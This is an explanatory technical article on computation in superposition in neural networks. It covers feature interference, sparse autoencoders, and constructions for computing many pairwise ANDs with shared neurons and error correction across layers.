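# Computation in superposition: what theoretical constructions allow and what sparse autoencoders find

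## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than a layer has numbers, by giving each property a pattern spread over many of them. Computation in superposition is the stronger idea that the network also computes new properties using fewer neurons than there are properties. A sparse autoencoder is a tool meant to separate the overlapping patterns.

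### Neurons and features

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces on one input, and the length of that list, d, is the layer's width or dimension. In the simplest kind of layer, each number comes from one neuron. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, the output is ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the vector of inputs, w the vector of weights, b the bias, and ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Without the cutoff at zero, each output of a stack of such layers would be a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

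Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

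One response is to stop looking at single neurons and look for directions. Call a property of the input that the network represents a feature, and suppose for simplicity that it is either present (1) or absent (0). Give feature i a direction φᵢ, a list of d numbers. The activation vector on input x is then the sum of the directions of whichever features are present:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₘ(x)φₘ

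As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the features can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be a plain sum. The assumption that real networks have this form is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Evidence such as word-vector arithmetic ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen") supports it for some features.

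A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If m features each have a direction and m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features that each have their own neuron and rotates the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. A polysemantic neuron on its own is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

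### Interference

A later layer can make use of a feature only if it can read the feature's value out of the activations. The simplest way is a weighted sum, and the list of weights is the feature's read-off vector. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, set a strict standard for this: the weighted sum must come within ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. When the directions have length 1 and overlap only slightly, each direction can serve as its own read-off vector. Reading feature i then gives

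φᵢ·a = fᵢ + (the sum of φᵢ·φⱼ over the other active features j)

The second term is interference. Only active features contribute to it, so it depends on k, the number of features active at once, rather than on the total number of features. Sparsity means that k is small.

The overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. The interference from k such overlaps, which are as often negative as positive, has a typical size of √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the same order for a random code.

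In a layer of width 1,024 that stores 10,000 features, with 16 active at a time, the typical interference is √(16/1,024) = 0.125. If a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an absent feature gives a false positive only when its interference exceeds four times the typical size. This happens about 3 times in 100,000, so the 10,000 features produce roughly one false positive for every three inputs. With 64 features active, typical interference doubles to 0.25, the threshold is only twice that, and each input produces more than 200 false positives. Increasing the total number of features requires much less extra width than increasing the number active at once. With a million features and 16 active, doubling the width to 2,048 reduces false positives to about one per hundred inputs. For a fixed number of active features k, the width needed grows only with the logarithm of the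 total number of features m.

This calculation assumes that which features are active is unrelated to their directions. Li and colleagues also treat the case in which an adversary picks the active features after seeing the directions. The adversary can choose features that all point partly towards the same read-off vector, and the interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k. In the example above, the 16 features that overlap most with an absent one would push its reading to about 1.6, well above the value of a feature that is present. Features in real text do not occur independently of one another, so the random case may underestimate the interference, or overestimate it if training arranges the directions to reduce interference.

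### What trained toy networks store

Random directions show that there is room for many features. To test whether training uses this room, Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs x of m feature values, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each network compressed x into d numbers with a matrix W, then computed an approximation of x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training minimised the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters had assigned.

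With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The smallest case, two Boolean features stored in a single number, shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. Shi and colleagues set h = f₁ − f₂ and read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and both look absent. If each is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other. At p = 0.05 these errors are 0.005 and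 0.05, and sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. A linear readout lacks this advantage because it explains at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it weakens the true signal somewhat.

This arrangement of features in opposite directions emerged during training. In runs with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, as expected when features are stored in opposite pairs. They also found triangles (three features in two dimensions), pentagons (five in two) and tetrahedra (four in three). The networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together and interfering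 directions to features that rarely did. When there were too few dimensions for two correlated features, the network sometimes merged them into one direction, which would make the original features harder to recover.

This is good evidence that ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and a layer has fewer dimensions than there are features. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters supplied the features, made most of them independent, and trained the network only to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over to real networks but are much less certain that its regular geometry will.

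### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can inspect the feature directions in a toy network, but nobody knows the directions in a language model, or even how many there are. Finding directions whose sparse sums reproduce a set of data is an old problem called dictionary learning. The method interpretability researchers have used most for this on language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned directions.

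An SAE is itself a small neural network. Its training data are activation vectors, collected by running a language model over a large body of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder first turns the activation vector a into n numbers, with n usually much larger than d:

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

Each of the n units is a latent, and its entry in z is how strongly it is active on this token (a word or piece of a word). A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

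â = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so â is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. This expression has the same form as the sum of features above. Researchers hope that the latents match the features, but the equations do not require it.

With more latents than dimensions, perfect copying would be easy and uninformative, so training has to force most latents to zero. The original recipe does this in the loss:

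L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter tunes. It stands in for a penalty on the number of active latents, whose average per token is called L0, because a count provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty favours small activations as well as few of them, so the latents activate more weakly than accurate reconstruction requires. Training can also lower the penalty without activating fewer latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the decoder directions at length 1 prevents this.

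Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps a chosen number of the largest latents, such as 32, and sets the others to zero. The experimenter therefore fixes L0 directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. At the same L0, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs. Other variants let the number of active latents differ between tokens. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

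A common score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation vector. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than predicting the average. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct is called the residual, or sometimes dark matter, and it is seldom negligible in language models. The score means little without L0, the average number of active latents per token, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier. A good score can mislead even at a very low L0. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by having a latent for every possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure.

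The other score measures how the reconstruction affects the language model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model, replaces the activation vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model gets at predicting text. This tests whether the SAE has kept the information the model uses to predict text, which may not be what varies most in the activations. It is hard to choose a good scale for the result. Many papers report the share of the loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero, but zeroing them damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4 that scored 98.2% on this scale. They prefer to estimate how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the same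 SAE inserted matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Storing, computing and recovering

Discussions of superposition often run together three claims that need different evidence.

According to the storage claim, a layer's activations represent more features than the layer has dimensions, and the features' values can be read from those activations. Experiments on toy networks show that this is true of those networks. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so a layer can store many more features than it has dimensions with little interference, provided few are active at once.

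The claim about computation is that a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, each a nonlinear function of the features it receives. Storing features in superposition does not imply this. The toy networks described so far only reproduce their inputs, although Elhage and colleagues also trained one to compute absolute values with shared neurons. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing the same number takes only on the order of log m′ dimensions when few are active at once.

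Recovery is the claim that the researcher's method, dictionary learning, finds the directions the network uses when given only samples of activations. This claim can be false even if the other two are true. An SAE's encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum and a simple cut-off. Shi and colleagues note that slower methods, which search for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector, can in theory read features from much narrower layers than a single linear map can. A method can also appear to succeed when the features are missing, because an SAE returns a dictionary for any activations, including ones that are not sparse sums of directions. Quite different dictionaries can also reconstruct the same data. Even a correctly identified direction may not affect what the model does next, and testing whether it does requires intervening on the model.

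The theoretical and empirical claims support one another to a degree. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that a trained network is in effect a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one. If that is right, a good dictionary would recover the larger network's neurons, and the theory of computation in superposition would describe how the smaller network imitates them. But the theory relies on weights that are chosen by hand and proved to work, which shows what a network of a given size can do, not whether training ever finds such weights. SAE results do come from trained models, but they show only what one method finds, under assumptions the model may not satisfy, so neither approach is enough on its own to establish what a trained model does. The open questions are how far the constructions describe real networks and whether the features of those networks are sparse and regular enough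 for dictionary learning to find them.

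## How one layer can compute every pairwise AND with shared neurons

The universal AND task is useful for showing that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, because it has so many outputs. The input is m Boolean features, at most k of them active at once, and the layer must make the logical AND of every pair available to whatever comes next. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features give 499,500 ANDs. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni posed the task in a 2024 forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and later expanded part of it, with Lawrence Chan, into the paper by Hänni and colleagues. One of their motivating examples is a vision model that detects a car by combining a feature for wheels low in the image with one for windows higher up. The number of neurons in their solution grows only as a power of log m.

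### What counts as computing an AND

One neuron can compute one AND exactly. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Using a separate neuron for each pair of m inputs takes m(m−1)/2 neurons and involves no superposition.

Hänni and colleagues call a feature linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is larger on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. Every pairwise AND is already linearly separable in the raw inputs, because the sum x + y is 2 when both features are present and at most 1 otherwise. By this standard, the layer has nothing left to compute and the task needs no neurons.

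They therefore use the stricter read-off standard from the previous section, which they call ε-linear representation. In symbols, with r as the read-off vector of feature f (plus a constant if necessary),

|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every allowed input x.

Computing the AND of two features x and y with an error below 1/4 requires a nonlinearity. The weighted sum (x + y)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when zero, one or two of the features are present, so it is off by 1/4 in every case. No other weighted sum plus a constant does better, because its values at (1,1) and (0,0) always add up to the same total as its values at (1,0) and (0,1). For AND, those totals should be 1 and 0, so the four errors have to make up a difference of 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

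The extra accuracy matters when several ANDs contribute to one result. Suppose a later neuron depends on (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄). Adding the best linear estimates of the two ANDs gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2. This estimate is the same whether only x₁ and x₂ are active or only x₁ and x₃ are, although the correct sum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A bounded error also lets later neurons combine features again. If the read-offs for two features x and y are each within ε of their true values, a neuron can add them and subtract 1 to get a total within 2ε of x + y − 1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's output is within 2ε of the AND. This step doubles the error bound, and errors continue to grow from layer to layer, so a deep network needs some way of correcting them.

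Linear separability gives no such guarantee, because the gap between inputs with and without the feature can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues consider inputs from a square with coordinates between −1 and 1, where one feature is "the first coordinate is above zero" and the other is "the second coordinate is above zero". Both are linearly separable. But there is a limit to how fast the output of a ReLU layer with fixed weights can change with its input, and inputs on opposite sides of zero can be arbitrarily close. No linear read-off can jump from near 0 to near 1 between them, so no such layer represents the AND with a small error. However, two ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present, so the example does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that no layer makes the AND even linearly separable.

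The toy models of Elhage and colleagues suggest a different standard, which Hänni and colleagues call ReLU-linear representation. Write F(x) for the list of true feature values and R for the matrix whose rows are the read-off vectors. The features have a ReLU-linear representation with error ε if

E‖F(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖ < ε,

where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of the error vector. Here the cutoff at zero costs one neuron per feature, and only the average error has to be small. The opposite pair from the previous section, h = f₁ − f₂, shows why this is too weak. If each feature is active 5% of the time independently, the average error is only about 0.0035. But h is 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is, so no later layer, however wide, can compute their AND.

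A guarantee for every allowed input requires a larger dimension than a high-probability guarantee, even for storage alone. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) bounds the dimension sufficient to read features linearly with high probability. This bound grows in proportion to k, while the corresponding bound for every input grows as k².

### Sharing neurons among pairs

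In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron helps compute the AND of many pairs of inputs. It reads a random subset of the inputs, giving each input a weight of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. A positive output means that at least two inputs in the subset are active, but one neuron's output isn't enough to determine which.

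To read the AND of features i and j, take all the neurons whose subsets contain both and average their outputs. There are about p²d of them. If i and j are active and nothing else is, each of these neurons outputs exactly 1. Other active features cause errors, always upwards, because an extra active input can only raise a neuron's total. The size of the error depends on how many of the pair are active:

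- If both are active, each of the other k − 2 active features adds 1 to the output of those neurons that also read it, which are a fraction p of the total. The expected error is (k − 2)p.
- If only one is active, it exactly cancels the bias. Each of the other k − 1 active features again adds 1 in a fraction p of the neurons, for an expected error of (k − 1)p.
- If neither is active, a neuron outputs something only when its subset contains at least two of the k active features. The expected error is kp − 1 + (1 − p)ᵏ, or roughly k(k − 1)p²/2 when kp is small.

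A smaller p therefore reduces the errors but leaves fewer neurons for each pair, which makes the average over them less reliable. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. For fixed k, the errors then shrink as 1/√d. They conclude that a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough, and that a random choice of subsets almost always works for all pairs and all allowed inputs at once.

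With m = 1,000, k = 3, d = 20,000 and p = 0.1, each neuron receives about 100 inputs and each pair of inputs shares about 200 neurons. There are 25 times as many ANDs as neurons.

| Active inputs | Correct AND | Expected read-off | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the pair, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| One of the pair and two others | 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
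| Three others | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The standard deviation is over random choices of the subsets, for a pair with exactly 200 shared neurons. For example, when one of the pair and two other features are active, each shared neuron outputs the number of those two others that it reads. That output has variance 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the average over 200 neurons has standard deviation √(0.18/200) = 0.03. On an input with three active features, 3 pairs are true, 2,991 have one active member and 496,506 have none, so nearly all the read-offs are close to 0.03, the average for pairs with no active member.

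These are typical values, but the guarantee must also cover unusual cases. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose a pair, its active member and two other active features, and some of them will produce readouts many standard deviations from the mean. Adding up the probabilities over all of them gives a chance of about one in a thousand that any false pair has a readout of 0.5 or more on any allowed input. A true pair's readout is never below 1, so a random choice of subsets will almost certainly give a layer from which a threshold at 0.75 recovers every AND exactly.

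Some of this layer's errors are still large. The same calculation predicts read-offs above 0.4 for some false pairs, which is worse than the error of 1/4 achievable from the raw inputs. Getting every error below about 0.1 takes around 320,000 neurons with p near 0.044, only modestly fewer than one neuron per pair, and each read-off must also subtract a constant 0.1. The saving becomes large as m increases, because the number of pairs grows as m² while the width grows as log m.

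The layer has 20,000 activations, not a separate output for each of the 499,500 ANDs. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* stresses that a later component would read off the ANDs it needs, and that no actual layer would list them all. The read-offs cannot vary independently, since they are all weighted sums of the same 20,000 activations, but they can all be approximately right because at most three of the ANDs are true at once. The construction does not contradict the minimum width that Adler and Shavit proved, which applies to a network design that can produce any chosen list of ANDs in any order.

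### Inputs already in superposition

So far each input feature has had its own coordinate. In a deep network the features would usually arrive in superposition, as overlapping directions φ₁, …, φₘ in an activation vector a. Suppose this vector has the same width d as the layer. Each neuron now adds up estimates φᵢ·a of the features in its subset, instead of the features themselves, so its weight vector is the sum of those features' directions.

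Each estimate contains interference of typical size √(k/d), and a neuron adds up about pm estimates. If the interference terms are unrelated to one another, their sum has a typical size of √(pmk/d). When this approaches 1, which happens when pm is about d/k, neurons start to fire without two active inputs in their subsets. The connection probability p cannot fall much below 1/√d, or some pairs would have no neurons in common. For fixed k, the number of features m can therefore be at most about d^(3/2), ignoring factors of log m, so the layer needs about m^(2/3) neurons.

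Hänni and colleagues give this width, m^(2/3), in their abstract, but they give √m in Theorem 2. With a million features, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons before logarithmic factors. Both widths are for computing all pairwise ANDs of m input features that are in superposition. In Theorem 2, they claim only that a suitable set of feature directions exists. Their proof sketch in the main text attributes √m to careful tracking of the errors but does not show it. In the appendix, they derive the result from a theorem about a chosen list of ANDs, in which m also bounds the length of the list, and they do not explain the conversion back to input features. The argument above supports m^(2/3) for the random-subset layer. Neither width is a minimum for the task, since the paper also includes a result for random weights in which m can be any fixed power of d.

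Superposed inputs are a serious obstacle to this construction in layers of moderate size. In the worked example, each neuron sums about 100 estimates, so with three active features the interference is typically about √(300/d). Keeping it to 0.1 would require an input with 30,000 dimensions, thirty times as many as would be needed to give each of the 1,000 features its own coordinate. Even if we allow interference of 0.3, with k = 3 and 200 neurons per pair, the features outnumber the neurons only when the layer has more than about 220,000 neurons.

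The difficulty comes from adding many estimates in one neuron, since storing the features takes much less width. Li and colleagues study how many dimensions the stored vector needs when every AND has its own threshold unit, so that no neurons are shared. Each unit adds the estimates of two features, which would give 0, 1 or 2 without interference, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the active features are random and log k is much smaller than log m. Then about 8k log m dimensions are enough for every AND to be right with high probability if the threshold is 1.5, and about 2k log m are enough with the best threshold. The best threshold is above 1.5 because inactive features far outnumber active ones and so produce the largest interference. Getting every AND right for every possible choice of active features, with the threshold at 1.5, takes on the order of k² log m dimensions.

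Computing only some of the ANDs eases the problem. In a variant from *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, each pair on a chosen list gets a small random set of neurons, and each feature connects to the sets of all the pairs it belongs to. Each neuron then takes input from fewer features. If the pairs are spread evenly enough over the features, the layer can compute about d² ANDs, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly one per weight. This works even when the number of stored features grows faster than any power of d.

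Another approach is to change the nonlinearity. The product of two Boolean features is their AND, and a product can be written as a difference of squares, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If the stored features occupy r dimensions, about r² neurons that square their inputs can express every product of two weighted sums of the r coordinates. These products include (φᵢ·a)(φⱼ·a), which equals the AND of features i and j apart from interference. With d = r² neurons, the number of features m is limited only by how many fit in r dimensions, which is exponential in √d. The forum post leaves open whether ReLU neurons can do as well.

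### ANDs of three or more inputs

To extend the random-subset construction to the AND of n features, the bias becomes −(n − 1), so that a neuron responds only when at least n inputs in its subset are active, and the read-off averages the neurons whose subsets contain all n features. There are about pⁿd such neurons, so p has to be larger than for pairs. Hänni and colleagues use p = log²m/d^(1/n).

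With 1,000 features there are about 166 million triples. At p = 0.1, a layer of 20,000 neurons has about 20 neurons for each triple, and getting back to 200 would take 200,000 neurons. When at most three features are active, the read-off for a triple is exactly 1 if all three of its features are active. If two of its features and one other are active, the expected read-off is 0.1, and in all other cases it is lower.

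A layer with a bias of −1 can also provide larger ANDs without any new neurons. Write v(i,j) for the average output of the neurons that read both i and j, and v(i,j,l) for the average over those that read i, j and l. The AND of all three is approximately

v(i,j) + v(i,l) + v(j,l) − v(i,j,l).

If all three are active and interference is small, each pair average is 1 and the triple average is 2, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If two are active, one pair average and the triple average are both 1, so they cancel. If one or none is active, every term is 0. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives a similar formula for any fixed number of inputs. That formula needs a larger p than pairs alone, which makes the interference decrease more slowly as the layer grows.

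These ANDs are enough to build any other Boolean function of a few inputs. For example, x OR y is x + y − (x AND y), and x XOR y, which is true when exactly one input is true, is x + y − 2(x AND y). But a function of n inputs can require up to 2ⁿ terms, and their errors add up. Hänni and colleagues use this method to compute a circuit of several steps in a single layer. A circuit with L steps of two-input gates can depend on 2^L inputs, so the number of neurons grows exponentially with L.

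### Conditions on layer size and inputs

The theorem for pairs is asymptotic and describes what happens as m becomes very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m, in base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. This is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but for 1,000 features log⁸m is about 10⁸, or roughly 200 neurons for every pair.

Much of this comes from the proof, whose final step uses a loose error bound of log⁴m/√d. For fixed k, the largest error in the paper's own case-by-case bounds is of order log²m/√d, which would require a width of log⁴m/ε². With k = 3 and errors below about 0.1, the calculation used for the worked example gives roughly 590,000 neurons for a million features, compared with 500 billion pairs. The construction therefore saves neurons at concrete sizes, but the saving depends on having many features with very few active. According to the forum post,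 if real models do something similar, their version probably differs in important ways that keep errors low at realistic widths.

The features also have to be Boolean. If a single feature took the value 2, every neuron that reads it would output 1, so every pair containing it would appear to be true. Two features with the value 0.5 would give an output of 0. Hänni and colleagues think that features with several or continuous values may well be common in real networks, and leave these for future work.

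The remaining condition is that k stays fixed as m grows. If ten features were active in the worked example, a false pair with one active member would read about 0.9, almost the same as a true pair with nothing else active. Reducing p would fix this, but p must fall in proportion to 1/k to keep the error constant. The width must then grow at least as fast as k² to keep the same number of neurons per pair. Even ten active features would require about as many neurons as there are pairs. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

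## How computation in superposition continues over many layers

Small read-off errors do little harm in a single superposed layer, because thresholding any individual AND removes them. In a deep network, the next layer takes both the values and their errors as input. Computing an AND at most doubles the error, but superposition makes it grow much faster, because the error in each feature spreads to all the others.

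### Why errors grow

Suppose a layer estimates all m features, with an error eᵢ in feature i, and writes the estimates along a new set of nearly perpendicular directions ψ₁, …, ψₘ in d dimensions. Reading feature j from the result gives

ψⱼ·a = fⱼ + eⱼ + (the sum of (fᵢ + eᵢ) ψᵢ·ψⱼ over all other features i)

The terms with fᵢ are ordinary interference from the k active features. The terms with eᵢ come from all m features, including the absent ones. If the errors have typical size ε and are unrelated to the directions, the eᵢ terms add up to about ε√(m/d), which is larger than ε whenever there are more features than dimensions.

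In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, with 16 active, the typical interference was 0.125. Copying the features into a second layer of the same width raises the typical error to about 0.43. A third layer raises it to about 1.4, which is larger than the value of an active feature.

After one layer, the estimates of absent features are no longer exactly zero. Applying a threshold to each estimate would reset them to zero, but this takes one neuron per feature, so the layer would no longer have fewer neurons than features. The known remedies remove this noise using only the d shared neurons.

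### Rounding between AND layers

Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which takes in noisy features and outputs the same features with less noise. This layer gives every feature a new random code. Each neuron reads a given feature with probability 1/√(kd), using a random weight of +1 or −1, so a feature's code covers about √(d/k) neurons. If the incoming feature values were exact, each neuron's total would be a whole number. It would be 0 if none of the neuron's features were active, and 1 or −1 if one were.

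The layer then rounds each total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The building block is

3·ReLU(t − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(t − 2/3),

which is 0 for totals t up to 1/3 and 1 for totals from 2/3 upwards. Four shifted or mirrored copies of it make a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Any error smaller than 1/3 disappears completely. Unless three or more active features meet in one neuron, which is rare, the output is exactly the sum of the active features' codes. New read-off errors arise only where two codes share neurons, and their size is about √(k/d), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the error was before.

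The rounding works only if the incoming errors are small enough. Each neuron adds up about m/√(kd) estimates, and errors of size ε shift its total by about ε√(m/√(kd)). Because the signs are random, this holds even if the errors are correlated. For fixed k, a good superposed layer produces errors of around 1/√d, so the shift stays below 1/3 as long as m is less than about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors.

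A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a Boolean circuit with about d^1.5 gates at each step. It uses two layers per step, and the number of steps can be any fixed power of m. The circuit must stay sparse, with at most k values true at the input and at every intermediate step. The width the theorem requires grows as k².

The theorem excludes a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs, on which the network may give wrong answers. "Negligible" means that the chance of failure falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m as m grows. For fixed k there are only about mᵏ possible inputs, so some choice of the random weights works for all of them, by an argument in the paper's appendix. That argument fails if k grows as a power of m, because there are then too many inputs.

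The method needs very large layers. Suppose a layer has a million rounding units and carries 5 million features, four of them active. Each feature's code covers 500 units, and each unit adds up about 2,500 estimates. If the incoming errors are √(k/d) = 0.002, the totals are typically off by 0.1, and about one unit in a thousand rounds wrongly. These errors matter little when a read-off averages over 500 units. With 10,000 units and 50,000 features, the totals are typically off by 0.32, and nearly three units in ten round wrongly. Each unit also requires eight ReLU neurons, so even the larger layer has more neurons than features. The method saves neurons only in still wider layers.

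Hänni and colleagues also prove that layers with random weights compute all the pairwise ANDs. Chaining these layers takes an extra step, because the read-offs are accurate only if all input vectors have about the same length, and the length varies with the number of active features. A further two-layer network estimates each vector's length and adds enough of one random direction to make the lengths about equal.

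Rounding works only if features take a fixed set of values. If a feature could take any value between 0 and 1, the correction layer would erase the value along with the noise. Rounding would also produce plateaus, where small changes to the activations leave the output unchanged. Researchers have looked for these plateaus in language models.

### Separate channels for separate results

Adler and Shavit's construction removes the errors completely. It computes any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, close to the lower bound they proved. Each feature's code is a random set of about log m′ neurons, all of which equal 1 when the feature is active.

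Each layer first estimates every input feature by averaging over its set, then writes the estimates into the neurons that compute the ANDs. The network never holds the full list of estimates, because it uses only the d × d product of the decoding matrix and the following encoding matrix, which is computed in advance.

The best way to compute an AND depends on the influence of its inputs. An input's influence is the number of ANDs on the list that use it. Adler and Shavit call an input light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the m′ ANDs on the list, which is about 32 for a list of a million, and heavy otherwise.

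Each AND of two light inputs has its own random set of about log m′ neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs write to every neuron in the channel, and the usual bias of −1 turns their sum into an AND. The layer averages over the channel and writes the result into a new code for the next layer. According to Adler and Shavit, later experiments found these channels in small trained networks.

The channels overlap because there are many more ANDs than neurons. An input that appears in t ANDs feeds into about t log m′ neurons, so two such inputs share about (t log m′)²/d neurons by chance. When t = m′^(1/4) and d = √m′ log m′, this is log m′ neurons, the size of a whole channel. If inputs appeared in more ANDs than this, there would be too many chance overlaps for the averaging to remove.

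A heavy input therefore uses a single random set of neurons for all its ANDs. The layer computes the AND of two heavy inputs by averaging over the neurons they share, much as in the random-subset layer. This causes more background activity per input, but there are at most 2m′^(3/4) heavy inputs, because each AND uses two inputs.

For an AND of one light and one heavy input, the light input writes only to neurons that belong to its heavy partners. This fails for inputs that appear in more than √m′ ANDs, because too many light partners would write to the same neurons. These very heavy inputs get codes that do not overlap. An extra neuron detects when two of them are active at once and shuts down this part of the layer, while another part computes their AND. The parts use separate neurons and do not interfere with one another.

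By this point, every neuron that should be 1 is at least 3/4, and every neuron that should be 0 is at most 1/4. Two more steps restore the exact values by computing y = ReLU(x − 1/4) for each neuron's value x, then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The next layer then starts from an exact code, so errors cannot build up with depth. Some random codes may give wrong answers, but the builder can test a layer on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if any answer is wrong, which leaves no excluded inputs, unlike the rounding theorem.

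The drawback is a much stricter limit on how many features can be active. The basic construction allows only two active inputs, so at most one AND is true and a second layer of ANDs has nothing to combine. Useful deep circuits of ANDs therefore need more active inputs. To allow k of them, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the construction, each containing a random half of the inputs, and switch off any copy with more than two active inputs. With on the order of k·2ᵏ·log m copies, every pair of active inputs appears in at least one copy where no other input is active. For ten active features, k·2ᵏ is 10,240, while the corresponding factor in Hänni and colleagues' width is k² = 100.

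### Embedding many small networks in a large one

In 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. The aim is to embed T small networks, each with w neurons per layer, in one large network with d neurons per layer, where d is much smaller than Tw. At most k of the small networks are active on any input, and the others receive an input of zero. The small networks can compute anything, and their internal representations need not be Boolean or sparse, but they must tolerate some noise in their neurons.

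Apollo Research concluded that the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the small networks together, up to a logarithmic factor. A large layer has d² weights and a small one has w², so T, the number of small networks, can be about d²/(kw²). If each small network had its own neurons, only d/w small networks would fit.

Information theory also suggests that capacity should depend on the number of parameters, because the weights of the large network have to contain enough bits to specify T arbitrary small networks.

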